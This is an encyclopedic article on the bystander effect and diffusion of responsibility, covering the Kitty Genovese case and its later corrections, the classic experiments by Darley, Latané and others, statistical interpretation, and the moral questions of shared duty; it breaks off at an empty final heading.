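# The bystander effect and diffusion of responsibility in groups and organizations

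## The Genovese case and the question it raised

The bystander effect is the tendency of people to be less likely to act, or slower to act, when other observers are present or when they believe others are. Social psychologists first demonstrated it in staged emergencies in the late 1960s and have since proposed several explanations. The best known is diffusion of responsibility, in which each observer feels less personally obliged to act, and less exposed to blame, because others could act. Later researchers looked for the same pattern among employees who all know of a problem at work and among inspectors who check the same item. The effect is also relevant to how AI companies, researchers and officials respond when several of them see the same sign of danger. The research began with a murder in New York and a newspaper account that got most of the striking details wrong.

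### The newspaper story

Early on March 13, 1964, Winston Moseley followed Catherine "Kitty" Genovese, a 28-year-old bar manager, to her home in Kew Gardens, a quiet part of Queens, and attacked her with a knife. She died on the way to the hospital. The city had 636 murders that year, and the *New York Times* covered this one in four paragraphs. Ten days later, according to *Kitty, 40 Years Later* (Rasenberger, 2004), the paper's metropolitan editor, A. M. Rosenthal, had lunch with the police commissioner, who mentioned 38 witnesses. Rosenthal assigned the story to a reporter, Martin Gansberg, that afternoon.

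The article ran on the front page on March 27. Gansberg wrote that 38 law-abiding citizens had watched for more than half an hour while a killer stalked and stabbed a woman in three attacks. He reported that nobody called the police during the assault and that one witness called after she was dead. A neighbor's explanation, "I didn't want to get involved," became the most quoted line of the case.

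Most commentators looked for a fault in the witnesses or in the city. One psychiatrist blamed television, while other commentators cited moral decay or the alienation of city life. Rosenthal blamed apathy and made that argument in a short book.

### What Darley and Latané asked instead

Rosenthal claimed in his book that each of the 38 witnesses had done what they might have done alone on any night, and that they all happened to do it on the same night. Bibb Latané, then a psychologist at Columbia University, did not believe this. In *The “Myth” of Kitty Genovese*, Latané (2014) recalled that he and John Darley of New York University, with several colleagues, designed experiments to test whether the number of witnesses, which had made the story sensational, had also contributed to their failure to help.

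In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) predicted that as the number of bystanders grows, each one becomes less likely to help, or slower to do so. Each witness in the Genovese case could see lights and figures in other windows and so knew that others were watching, but could not tell what they were doing. The pressure to help, which would fall entirely on a lone witness, is shared when others are watching, as is any blame for doing nothing. Someone else may also have called the police already, which would make another call pointless.

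Apathy does not explain why the number of witnesses should matter, because an indifferent person should be as indifferent alone as in company. Fear of injury, embarrassment or days lost to police procedures can also hold back a lone witness, so fear by itself does not explain it either. An experimenter can separate these explanations by varying the number of observers and holding everything else fixed. Darley and Latané did this in an experiment in which students overheard what sounded like a seizure.

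Moseley's arrest was also hard to reconcile with the theory of citywide apathy. Latané points out that the police caught him after a neighbor called about a burglary, in an area much like Kew Gardens. He attributes the different response to the social setting, for instance that fewer people are at home in the daytime. One anecdote can't settle whether that explanation is right.

### What the witnesses saw and did

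*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) is the fullest correction in the psychological literature. It draws on the trial transcript, other legal documents, and the research of Joseph De May, a maritime lawyer who lived in Kew Gardens and had taken up the case as a hobby.

Moseley attacked Genovese twice, not three times. He first stabbed her on Austin Street, across from a ten-story apartment house called the Mowbray. A resident, Robert Mozer, shouted at him from a window, and Moseley ran to his car. American Heritage's *The Myths Surrounding Kitty Genovese's Murder* puts this attack at a minute or two at most. Genovese then walked unsteadily around the corner to the back of her building, where she collapsed in a foyer. Moseley came back, found her there and attacked her again, this time for longer. Only one known witness, a man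 who lived at the top of the stairs, could have seen the second attack. Nobody at a window on Austin Street could have watched for half an hour, because Genovese and Moseley were out of view for most of that time.

Five residents testified at the trial. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One, Irene Frost, saw two people standing close together, "not fighting or anything," and went back to bed. Charles Skoller, who helped prosecute Moseley, told Rasenberger that his office found only about half a dozen usable witnesses who saw what was going on. Nobody has produced a list of the 38. The writer Kevin Cook later found a file of the first police interviews, which covered 49 people, some of whom shared an apartment. He believes the figure of 38 came from an official who counted the entries in that file.

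The correction is less complete on how many people heard the attack. Skoller thought that many people, possibly more than 38, had heard the screams, and that anyone who did must have known a vicious crime was under way. De May replies that many residents were elderly, that nearly all of them woke from deep sleep behind closed windows, and that a nearby bar had accustomed them to noisy quarrels. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he also questioned whether a woman with a punctured lung could have screamed for half an hour.

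Some people did act. Mozer's shout ended the first attack. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, swore in an affidavit that his father then called the police, and other residents have made similar claims. These accounts came decades later and no record of the calls has turned up, so Manning and colleagues treat them as inconclusive. New York had no 911 number in 1964, and callers to the local station sometimes got a rude answer.

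The clearest case of help is Sophia Farrar, who lived across the hall from Genovese. According to Skoller, the man at the top of the stairs telephoned Farrar, who called the police at once and ran down. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported after her death that she forced open the wedged vestibule door, shouted to a neighbor to call the police, and held Genovese until the ambulance came. When Moseley died in 2016, the *New York Times* conceded in his obituary that its 1964 article had "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived." The obituary, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), reports that two people called the police afterward. It also gives the age of the woman who held Genovese as 70, though Farrar was about 36.

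Manning and colleagues go further than their own material allows when they conclude that there is no evidence that witnesses remained inactive. They quote Skoller's statement that the prosecution kept two witnesses off the stand because their "horrible conduct" might distract the jury. De May's website, Old Kew Gardens, reports Skoller's account that Joseph Fink, the night elevator operator at the Mowbray, saw the first stabbings and understood exactly what was happening. So a few people knew and failed to help in time, a larger number heard something and misread it or went back to sleep, and there was no crowd of 38 spectators.

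### Why the experiments do not depend on the story

Darley and Latané opened their 1968 paper by presenting the newspaper version as fact. The story suggested their hypothesis, but their evidence came from a laboratory comparison between people who believed they were alone and people who believed others were listening. Their results therefore do not depend on what happened on Austin Street. Manning and colleagues, who criticize the story, explicitly say that whether it was misconceived does not matter to the bystander effect.

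Even an accurate story would have done little to distinguish the apathy theory from Darley and Latané's, because both predict thirty-eight silent witnesses. Distinguishing them would require knowing how many of the same people would have called the police if each had been the only one awake, which no murder investigation can establish.

For Latané, the myth was Rosenthal's insistence that apathy caused the neighbors' inaction, not the number of people who heard screams. The experiments count against that explanation regardless of how many neighbors were at their windows.

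The error did affect what psychologists chose to study. The story appears in all ten of the popular undergraduate textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined. They argue that because of it, psychologists came to see a group of onlookers as a danger and were slow to ask when a group makes help more likely. They also discuss the psychologist Frances Cherry's objection that the experimenters carried over the number of witnesses from the Genovese case but left out a man's attack on a woman. That omission matters for understanding the case because many neighbors said they took the noise for a lovers' quarrel, and people in 1964 were reluctant to intervene between a man and his wife or girlfriend.

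### Five steps from seeing to acting

In their 1970 book, *The Unresponsive Bystander*, Latané and Darley broke the decision to help into five steps. Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology* gives the standard list. The steps would apply, for example, to a woman waiting on a crowded station platform where a man sits slumped on a bench.

1. She has to notice him. She may be looking at her phone, and good manners discourage staring at strangers.
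2. She has to interpret what she sees as an emergency. The man could be ill, drunk or asleep. Unsure, she glances at the other passengers, who look calm, and decides that he is asleep. They may have glanced at her and decided the same. This is pluralistic ignorance: observers who are privately worried take one another's outward calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.
3. She has to take responsibility. Suppose she does think he is ill. Forty other people could go to him, and so could the station staff. Diffusion of responsibility works at this step.
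4. She has to choose a response, such as shaking his shoulder, calling an ambulance or fetching a guard. What stops people here is mostly ignorance of a plainer sort. As *Empowering bystanders*, an article on academic bullying, explains, someone who already feels responsible may still hesitate for lack of knowledge or confidence.
5. She has to carry it out. She pictures the man waking up, annoyed, with the whole platform watching, and stays where she is. This is evaluation apprehension, the fear of looking foolish before others by reacting wrongly. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* lists it as the barrier to the last step, under its other name, audience inhibition.

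In practice, a mechanism can affect more than one step. Fear of looking foolish can also keep the woman on the platform from showing alarm at the second step, and her calm face then misleads everyone else. A person who has a 90 percent chance of getting past each of the five steps has only about a 59 percent chance of acting (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so a crowd that makes each step slightly harder can make that person much less likely to act.

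According to the corrected facts, the Kew Gardens witnesses stopped at different steps. Frost did not get past the second, recognizing an emergency, because he caught only a brief and innocent-looking glimpse. Mozer completed all five steps, shouted, and saw the attacker run. Anyone who then watched Genovese get up and walk away had some reason to think the trouble was over. The question of responsibility, as Darley and Latané posed it, arises only for someone like Fink, who understood what he saw. A misreading at the second step is a bystander effect only if the presence of other people contributed to it.

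### One observer's chance, the victim's chance, and two statistics

Rasenberger summed up the experiments by writing that the more bystanders there are, the smaller the chance that any of them will intervene, and that Genovese would therefore have been better off with one witness than with 38. This conflates two probabilities that Darley and Latané distinguished. Individual probability is the chance that a given observer acts. Group probability is the chance that at least one observer acts, which is what matters to the victim.

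With one witness, the probability that an individual helps equals the probability that the victim gets help. With several, the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a witness might call for help six times in ten when alone but only three times in ten as one of five. If the five decide independently, at least one of them will call about eight times in ten, so the victim is better off than with a single witness. The bystander effect, as defined above, concerns only the individual probability.

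Researchers who pool many experiments often report the size of the effect as an odds ratio when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a person helped. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* cites a 1981 review in which about 75% of people helped when alone and just under 53% when in groups. The odds of helping are then 0.75/0.25, or 3, for people alone, and roughly 0.53/0.47, or 1.13, for people in groups. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.38. A ratio of 1 would mean that being in a group made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that people helped less in groups. People in groups were about 71% as likely to help as people alone (0.53/0.75), not 38%, and the two figures differ this much because helping was common.

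When the outcome is a quantity, such as the seconds before a person acts, researchers usually use the standardized mean difference, g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals around their group's average), reduced slightly because small samples exaggerate the result. Suppose 13 people who are alone take an average of 60 seconds to report a problem, 13 people with others present take 90, and the standard deviation is 60 seconds in both groups. The difference is 30/60, or 0.5, and the correction for 26 people reduces it to 0.48. If the times follow a bell curve, about 68% of the people who were alone acted faster than the average person with others present. Researchers usually make g negative when people help less or more slowly with others present, so g in this example would be −0.48.

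## Diffusion of responsibility

Darley and Latané gave three reasons why an observer might hold back when others are present: responsibility is shared, blame is shared, and someone may have already acted. Only the third concerns whether the victim is already getting help, and if someone has acted, doing nothing is usually harmless. An observer can feel less obliged to help, or less exposed to blame, even when certain that nobody has acted. Telling observers that no one has called for help yet would therefore correct the false belief that someone had, but it might leave the other two reasons as strong as before.

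### The seizure experiment

The experimenters needed students to believe that others were listening, without knowing how those others were reacting. They recruited 72 New York University students, 59 women and 13 men, and seated each one alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The experimenter explained over the intercom that the group would discuss the personal problems of college life, that separate rooms would spare them embarrassment, and that he would not listen in. A switching device would turn on one microphone at a time, for about two minutes. The other participants were all tape recordings.

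A young man spoke first. He said he was finding New York and his studies difficult and admitted, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. The other voices followed, and the student spoke last. When the man's second turn came, he made a few calm remarks, then grew loud and incoherent, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and fell silent. Only the man's microphone was on, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out whether any of them had left their rooms. An assistant sat at the end of the corridor. The experimenters timed how long the student took to come out, and ended the trial if the student had not done so after six minutes.

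The main comparison involved only women, and only the number of taped voices differed.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Responded by the end of the fit | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 percent of those who thought four others had heard it. No student who failed to report it within the first three minutes did so later, so a longer wait would probably have changed little. Darley and Latané also used these data to estimate the probability that at least one person in a group would help.

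The samples were so small that in a group of 13, each student counts for nearly 8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true helping rates that fit the data, runs from about 58 to 96 percent for students who thought they were alone and from about 13 to 58 percent for those who thought four others were listening. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that believing others were listening reduced helping, but only a rough idea of how much. Adding one other listener did not slow the students enough to rule out chance.

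When the experimenter came in to end the session, many of the students who had stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked whether the man was all right. They did not look apathetic and seemed, if anything, more upset than the students who had reported the seizure. Darley and Latané concluded that these students had never decided against helping and were still torn between guilt at leaving the man to suffer and worry about overreacting, ruining the experiment or breaking the anonymity that the experimenter had stressed.

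Personality tests did not predict who would help. The students completed scales for Machiavellianism, anomie (a sense of being cut off from society's norms), authoritarianism, need for approval and social responsibility. Of 16 personal measures, only the size of the community where students grew up correlated significantly with how quickly they helped. Students from larger communities were somewhat slower, but one significant correlation in 16 is about what chance would produce. These results count against the idea that non-helpers are a different kind of person, but they do not show that personality is irrelevant. With about 63 students, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.25 would not have been statistically significant.

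Students who believed that others were listening said they had been aware of them but that this had not affected what they did. The comparison between groups contradicts this. The students' denial also leaves the experiment without direct evidence for diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané wrote in their summary that the presence of others reduced feelings of personal responsibility, but they measured how quickly students responded, and a checklist of thoughts that the students filled in afterward showed no differences between groups. The result is equally consistent with shared responsibility, shared blame and the belief that someone had already gone for help.

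### Direct help and reporting

In another variation, one of the taped voices belonged to a premedical student who said he sometimes worked in the emergency wards at Bellevue Hospital. *The Effect of the Presence of Others on Bystander Intervention* (Bickman, 1969) reports that Darley had expected this version to produce the strongest diffusion, since someone so well qualified should relieve everyone else of responsibility. The student's presence had no detectable effect, but only five women heard this version, and all five responded before the fit ended.

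Darley and Latané explained the result by distinguishing two ways of dealing with an emergency. Direct intervention, such as breaking up a fight, putting out a fire or swimming out to someone who is drowning, often takes skill or strength and can be dangerous. Reportorial intervention means telling someone qualified to handle the problem, such as the police. The students in the experiment were reporting, and anyone can walk down a corridor and find an assistant without medical training.

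Most warnings in organizations are reports in this sense. A technician who notices corrosion on a pipe usually tells a supervisor rather than replacing the pipe. Almost anyone who saw the corrosion could report it, so no one is the obvious person to do it because of their skills.

In *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, Schwartz and Clausen (1970) repeated the seizure study with a larger sample of 179 students, and their results complicate the explanation. Women were slower to help when they believed others were present, and slower still when one of the others was medically competent, but men did not slow down when others were present. With more bystanders, reporting fell while direct help stayed the same. When one bystander was medically competent, direct help fell and reporting rose, perhaps because people left treatment to the expert but still felt able to fetch someone.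 The result for the number of bystanders comes only from the women in this one experiment, but if it holds outside the laboratory, the number of observers matters most for reporting, which is the kind of help organizations depend on.

Schwartz and Clausen also found that both effects were especially strong among women who were inclined to accept reasons for denying responsibility. The scales in the original study mostly measured broader traits, which may be one reason they predicted nothing.

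### When the other bystander cannot help

Large and small groups differ in several ways at once, so a cleaner test of diffusion keeps the number of bystanders fixed and varies whether the others can act. Bickman's example is a swimmer who sees someone drowning and knows that nobody else on the shore can swim. If responsibility is what matters, the swimmer should behave like someone who is alone.

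Bickman tested this with 135 women at Brooklyn College who thought they were taking part in a telepathy experiment over an intercom. Partway through, one of the other participants cried out that a bookcase was falling on her. A crash followed, then silence. All the voices were recordings. Fifteen of the women believed that nobody else had heard the crash. The other 120 each believed that there was one other listener, who was in a nearby cubicle for half of them and in another building, too far away to help, for the rest.

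Within a minute, 50 percent of the women with a nearby bystander had gone to the experimenter, compared with 72 percent of those whose fellow bystander was in the other building. Twenty-three percent of the first group never went, compared with 10 percent of the second. Similar shares of the two groups thought the victim was hurt (65 and 75 percent, a difference that could be due to chance). So the bystander's location seems to have affected whether a woman took responsibility, but to have had little effect on whether she recognized an emergency.

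In sessions where the other bystander said nothing after the crash, women whose fellow bystander was out of reach in another building responded about as fast as women who were alone, while women whose fellow bystander was nearby responded more slowly. Each of these groups had 15 members, too few to establish that any two groups were really equal. When the bystander in the other building said in alarm that the victim must be hurt, women responded faster than those who were alone. Within 20 seconds, 80 percent of them had gone for help, compared with 48 percent of the women who were alone.

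Some women seem to have imagined other people who could help. Two of the women who were alone did not help, and both said they had assumed the experimenter would hear of the accident some other way. Eleven women whose fellow bystander was in the other building said afterward that she could have helped, and these women tended to respond more slowly. They may have been confused about where everyone was, but Bickman suspected that they wanted someone else to be responsible.

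Bickman also argued against shared blame as an explanation. A person hoping to share the blame should be relieved to learn that the other bystander had done nothing either, but the women who had stayed in their cubicles were upset to find that the experimenter knew nothing of the accident. Of the 14 who had a nearby bystander and never helped, 6 said they thought the bystander would tell the experimenter, 7 were afraid of ruining the experiment, and nobody mentioned blame. Their not mentioning blame is weak evidence, because few people would tell an experimenter that they had stayed put in order to share it. Bickman added that blame can be shared only if nobody helps, so a person who expects someone else to help has no reason to count on sharing it. But an observer who is unsure what the others will do can take comfort in thinking both that someone may help and that the blame will be shared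 if nobody does.

A bystander who is too far away to help does not share the duty to help or the blame for not helping, and cannot already have gone for help. Bickman's main comparison therefore removed all three of Darley and Latané's reasons at once. It shows that other bystanders make an observer less likely to help mainly when they could help too, but not which of the three reasons matters most.

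Korte (1970), in *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses*, ran a similar test with 60 men at Harvard's summer school. Each man was in an intercom discussion with two other participants, whose voices were on tape, when the experimenter appeared to have a severe asthma attack. Half the men believed that straps for physiological recording held the other two in their chairs. Of these men, 15 of 30 (50 percent) found the experimenter, compared with 11 of 30 (37 percent) of those who thought the others were free to move. Korte reported the difference as marginally significant (p < .07), but in a simple comparison of two groups that size, a gap at least as large would occur by chance about three times in ten. The experiment is weak evidence on its own, though its result is in the same direction as Bickman's.

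Korte also found that men helped less when they heard the other participants express alarm. Of those men, 35 percent found the experimenter, compared with 55 percent of the men who heard nothing from the others. Korte had expected the opposite. He suggested that listeners take an alarmed comment as a sign that the speaker is likely to do something, and the men's ratings of how likely the others were to have left their rooms supported this explanation. One man who stayed in his room wrote during the attack that, if it was real, "the other two can take care of him." In Bickman's experiment, alarmed comments made people respond faster, so the same words can apparently either confirm that help is needed or suggest that it is on its way. Like the students in the seizure experiment, Korte's men misjudged their own behavior. Most of those who heard comments and answered the question said that the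 comments had made them more likely to help.

The presence of others could also hold people back through embarrassment or by making an emergency look harmless. In *Bystander reactions to a violent theft*, Schwartz and Gottlieb tried to separate these influences by exposing 72 male Israeli students to a violent crime during a staged discussion. They varied whether a student knew the other bystanders were not reacting and, independently, whether the others knew what he was doing. They also included students who were the only bystander, to isolate the effect of others' mere presence. They found that diffusion of responsibility reduced helping.

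### Asking someone to take charge

If diffusion leaves an observer without a clear duty, giving that person one should reverse it. *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975) describes thefts staged at Jones Beach, New York, in the summer of 1972. An accomplice took a portable radio from a beach blanket after its owner walked away. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009), 95 percent of the people who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings intervened, compared with one in five of those the owner had not asked. Moriarty found a difference in the same direction when a thief took a suitcase in New York cafeterias.

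The effect is very large for such a small request. *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (Austin, 1979) likewise reported that bystanders in a pretest would not intervene in a theft without a prior verbal commitment. Later in the same series of studies, however, the rate of intervention also depended on how much the theft harmed the victim.

Undoing diffusion may not be the only reason requests worked in Moriarty's experiments. People who had agreed to watch the radio were more likely to notice the theft, and noticing is the first of Latané and Darley's five steps. Agreeing also created a promise, which would bind even a person who was alone on the beach. Moriarty's own explanation was that commitment spares people the conflict that usually keeps bystanders from acting. The finding is useful as practical advice whichever explanation is right, because asking one particular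 person takes almost no effort.

### Whether company lowers the sense of control

More recent experiments look at how the presence of someone who could act in their place affects people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) asked whether diffusion of responsibility is only an excuse that people make afterward. Participants took actions with more or less unpleasant results, sometimes with someone else present who could also act. They reported less control when the other person was there, even though it was always obvious who had caused each result. A brain response to the results, recorded from the scalp, was also weaker.

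*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) describes how the same group then tested the idea in a brain scanner. Participants watched a balloon swell on a screen toward a pin. If they stopped it, they lost between 1 and 30 points, and fewer the longer they had waited. If it burst, they lost 80 to 99. On half the trials, a second player, in fact a computer program, could also stop the balloon, and if that player did so, the participant lost nothing. On trials that participants ended themselves, they felt about half a point less control, on a scale from 1 to 8, when the other player could have acted. The researchers suggest that guessing at another person's intentions makes it harder to decide when to act, and that a harder decision feels less like one's own.

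The analysis covered 20 people who did act, and the plausible range for the difference was 0.12 to 0.95 points. Bystanders who do nothing may also feel less in control, but these experiments do not show that the feeling keeps anyone from acting.

In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (2022), El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami had 40 people choose between gambles alone, with one partner or in a group of five. In a fourth condition, somebody else chose for them. Participants felt less responsible at each step. Their reports were fairly accurate because, unlike in the balloon task, their actual influence fell too. In pairs, the computer picked one of the two choices. In groups, the majority decided, so if the other four members voted at random, one person's vote would decide the outcome only when the others split two against two, which happens 3 times in 8. Participants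 also took more credit for good results with others than alone, provided the group had chosen what they wanted, but they did not disown bad results any more than they did alone. This gives little support to the idea that people use groups mainly to escape blame.

Working with others can also strengthen the sense of control. *Turning on the we-mode*, a systematic review of research on joint action, reports that this can happen when partners share a goal and feel accountable for their own roles. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* describes a similar idea, in which people with different parts in one task, such as two people moving a table, feel joint control in addition to personal control. Bystanders, by contrast, have neither roles nor an agreed plan. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on people working with machines, reports that the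 presence of a robot can also lower a person's sense of control. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, link the drop to people treating the robot as something with intentions.

### Feeling less responsible and being less responsible

All of these experiments measure what people feel or do. Whether a bystander is actually less responsible when others are present is a moral question, and the answer depends on the case.

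Suppose five strong swimmers are standing on a pier when a child falls in. Any of them could reach the child in time at little risk, and nobody else is near. Each feels that a fifth of the duty is his. Nobody goes in, and the child drowns.

If five swimmers on a pier let a child drown, and each knew he could have saved the child, each is about as much to blame as he would have been alone. Any swimmer who felt less responsible because others were there was mistaken, since the child would still have lived if he had gone in. If the duty to help were divided by the number of people present, each of a hundred swimmers would have only a hundredth of it. The nuisance of wet clothes might outweigh so small a duty, and the child could die without anyone having done much wrong, which is absurd.

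The case is hard because it does not follow that all five should have jumped. One rescuer is enough, and five might get in each other's way. A more plausible duty is to make sure that somebody goes, either by diving in or by seeing someone else dive in. On this view, a swimmer can be excused because another person is already acting, but not merely because others could act. If he only assumes that someone has gone, his excuse depends on how good his evidence is, and on a pier he could look. The students in the seizure experiment could not see whether anyone had gone for help, but a second report would have taken very little effort, so their uncertainty was a reason to go and find the assistant.

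In other cases, people really do have less responsibility. A lifeguard on duty has a stronger obligation than the people around her, who can reasonably leave the rescue to her unless she fails to respond. In El Zein and colleagues' study, each participant had one vote in five and often could not have changed the result. How much responsibility a person has depends on whether one person's action would have been enough.

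People in a group can be right to expect less blame, even when they deserve it. El Zein and colleagues cite evidence that people find it harder to punish a group than an individual for breaking a social norm. They also note that when no weapons of mass destruction were found in Iraq, intelligence agencies defended their reports by saying that everyone had agreed at the time. That agreement may well have protected each agency from criticism, but it would have made an agency less responsible only if its dissent could not have changed the decision, or if it had good reason to trust what the others had found.

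## How observers misread one another's inaction and fear looking foolish

The students in the seizure experiment could not see or hear how the other listeners were reacting. Most bystanders can, so they are also subject to two more mechanisms from the five-step account, pluralistic ignorance and evaluation apprehension.

In pluralistic ignorance, observers see one another's calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong. In evaluation apprehension, they hesitate to react because they fear looking foolish. A diner may be fairly sure that the man at the next table is choking and still stay seated, because if the man is only coughing, the whole restaurant will have seen the mistake. Under diffusion of responsibility, even someone who is certain of the emergency and indifferent to ridicule may leave it to others, as long as he believes they are there. Pluralistic ignorance also requires that he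 can see the others, and evaluation apprehension requires that they can see him or will hear what he did.

Darley and Latané pointed out in Time magazine that people find it embarrassing to look flustered in public. Nida (2024), in *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, adds that people usually try to stay calm while they check how others are reacting. As a result, everyone is looking at people who are deliberately hiding their reactions.

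### The smoke-filled room

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) reported an experiment that writers on AI risk later used as an analogy. Columbia University students who had come for what they thought was an interview filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. Smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. Within four minutes it was thick enough to interfere with sight and breathing, and the experimenters ended the trial after six minutes.

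| Who was in the room | Sample | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 students | 75% |
| One student and two confederates who ignored the smoke | 10 students | 10% |
| Three real students | 8 groups | 38% of groups |

The last figure refers to groups in which at least one of the three students reported the smoke, and it is far lower than it would be if the three had acted independently. Only one of the 24 students in the three-person groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes.

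Students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke, probably because they politely kept their eyes on their own papers. They typically took about 20 seconds, while students who were alone typically noticed it within about 5. That 15-second difference is too short to explain why most groups were still sitting there six minutes later.

The students who stayed had seen the smoke and decided it was harmless. They told the interviewer that it was steam, smog or vapor from the air conditioning, and some suggested "truth gas." None of them thought it was a fire. These explanations fit pluralistic ignorance, although the students may have come up with them during the interview to justify having sat through six minutes of smoke.

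The students who sat with confederates provide better evidence. Only 1 of 10 made a report when the two strangers beside them seemed unconcerned, whereas 31 percent of the women in the seizure experiment responded before the fit ended, even though they believed four unseen people were listening. The emergencies were different, and with only ten students the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. Still, it looks as though watching people do nothing discourages a response more than just knowing they are there. However, every student who had company could see the others and be seen by them, so some may have understood the danger but kept quiet because they were afraid of looking frightened.

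Researchers can measure pluralistic ignorance more directly when it lasts longer than a few minutes. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that rebuilds classic studies to test AI simulations of human participants, summarizes Prentice and Miller's surveys about drinking at Princeton University, published in 1993. In one survey, 132 students rated their own comfort with campus drinking below that of the average student. A second survey of 242 students, which also asked about friends and varied the order of the questions, found the same pattern. A third asked 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs and found that those who wrongly thought they were out of step with everyone else were less inclined to act on their views and felt more alienated. The Princeton students misjudged other people's doubts but kept their own, whereas the students in the smoke experiment seem to have talked themselves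 out of theirs. That is harder to correct, because by the end they may have had no worry left to reveal.

### Friends and strangers

If observers misjudge a situation because they misread blank faces, people who know each other well should do better. A mathematical model in *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) is consistent with this. In the model, pluralistic ignorance can arise whenever a group of strangers meets, and it cannot exist where people can easily tell what the others think and feel.

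Latané and Judith Rodin had tested friends against strangers in 1969, with 120 male Columbia students. A woman gave them a questionnaire and went into the next room. They then heard taped sounds of her climbing onto a chair to reach a stack of papers, falling, and moaning that she had hurt her foot and could not get something off it.

Seventy percent of the 26 men who were alone went to help or called out to her, compared with one of the 14 (7 percent) who sat with a passive confederate. At least one man helped in 8 of the 20 pairs of strangers (40 percent) and in 14 of the 20 pairs of friends (70 percent).

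The friends' 70 percent is the share of pairs in which at least one man helped, so it isn't directly comparable to the 70 percent of men who helped when alone. If two men each had a 70 percent chance of helping and decided independently, at least one would help 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). By the same calculation, the results for pairs imply that each friend had about a 45 percent chance of helping and each stranger about 23 percent. Friends therefore held each other back too, but less than strangers did. The difference between counting pairs and counting individuals may also explain why Time gave the rate for men with company as 20 percent. If one man got up in each of the eight stranger pairs that helped, then 8 men out of 40 did.

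Pluralistic ignorance is a natural explanation for the gap between friends and strangers, since a man can read a friend's face better and more easily ask him what he thinks the noise was. But he also has less to fear from a friend's ridicule, so evaluation apprehension predicts the same result. With only 20 pairs of each kind, chance could account for some of the gap.

Nida thinks that simply talking to the other people present can remove the bystander effect by clarifying what is happening. The results with friends give this some support, but Korte's asthma experiment is a reason for caution, because men in it helped less after hearing others express alarm. Talking can correct a misreading of the situation and still leave people just as willing to let someone else help.

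Seeing others help can also encourage people to help. Time describes a study by James Bryan of Northwestern University in which more drivers stopped for a woman with a flat tire if they had recently passed another woman who was already getting help.

### The price of a false alarm

van Bommel, van Prooijen and colleagues (2016), in *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior*, give two reasons why an audience makes people reluctant to step forward. One is the risk of having misread the situation. They cite a study in which participants could not tell whether another person was really choking, and in which highly masculine people were especially unlikely to help, perhaps because they were more worried about losing their poise. The other is that onlookers may take the helper for the cause of the trouble. A waiter who rushes over to a choking customer might look as if he had done something to him.

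Whether this fear could produce a bystander effect with no help from diffusion of responsibility is partly a mathematical question. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, imagine a passenger on a crowded bus who wonders whether to offer a seat to someone who might be pregnant. Each person who could disapprove has a chance *r* of doing so, independently of the rest. With *N* such people, the chance that at least one disapproves is

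s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

The passenger offers the seat if the expected pleasure of a good reception, 1 − *s*, is greater than the expected pain of a bad one, *sx*, where *s* is the chance of a bad reception and *x* is how many times more disapproval hurts than approval pleases. If *x* is 2, she offers it when *s* is below one third. Suppose each person independently has a 12 percent chance of disapproving. The chance that at least one disapproves is about 32 percent with three people, so she offers the seat, but about 40 percent with four, so she stays seated.

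The passenger and the need are the same in both cases, and she never thinks that someone else ought to offer. If *x* averages 2 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives about 99 percent of people willing to act in front of two potential critics, 64 percent in front of three and 15 percent in front of four. Ng and Clifton took their values for *x* from research on gains and losses of money, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same values apply to embarrassment. If people varied more in their sensitivity to embarrassment, the decline would be more gradual.

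The model reportedly accounts for the pattern in 42 studies of real bystanders. But diffusion of responsibility also predicts that willingness to help falls as the number of bystanders rises, so a good fit does not identify the mechanism. Fear of onlookers also does not convincingly explain the seizure experiment, because the other supposed listeners could not see the student leave her room.

In Ng and Clifton's model, people also learn from experience. In a typical run, someone whose help meets with disapproval grows more cautious until she stops helping. If she learns only from her own actions, she can then no longer discover that people might have welcomed her help. In the run they illustrate, a bad reception counts a hundred times as much as a good one, which makes this outcome likely. When everyone starts out with little fear, the fear can instead disappear completely.

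### Separating the mechanisms with cameras

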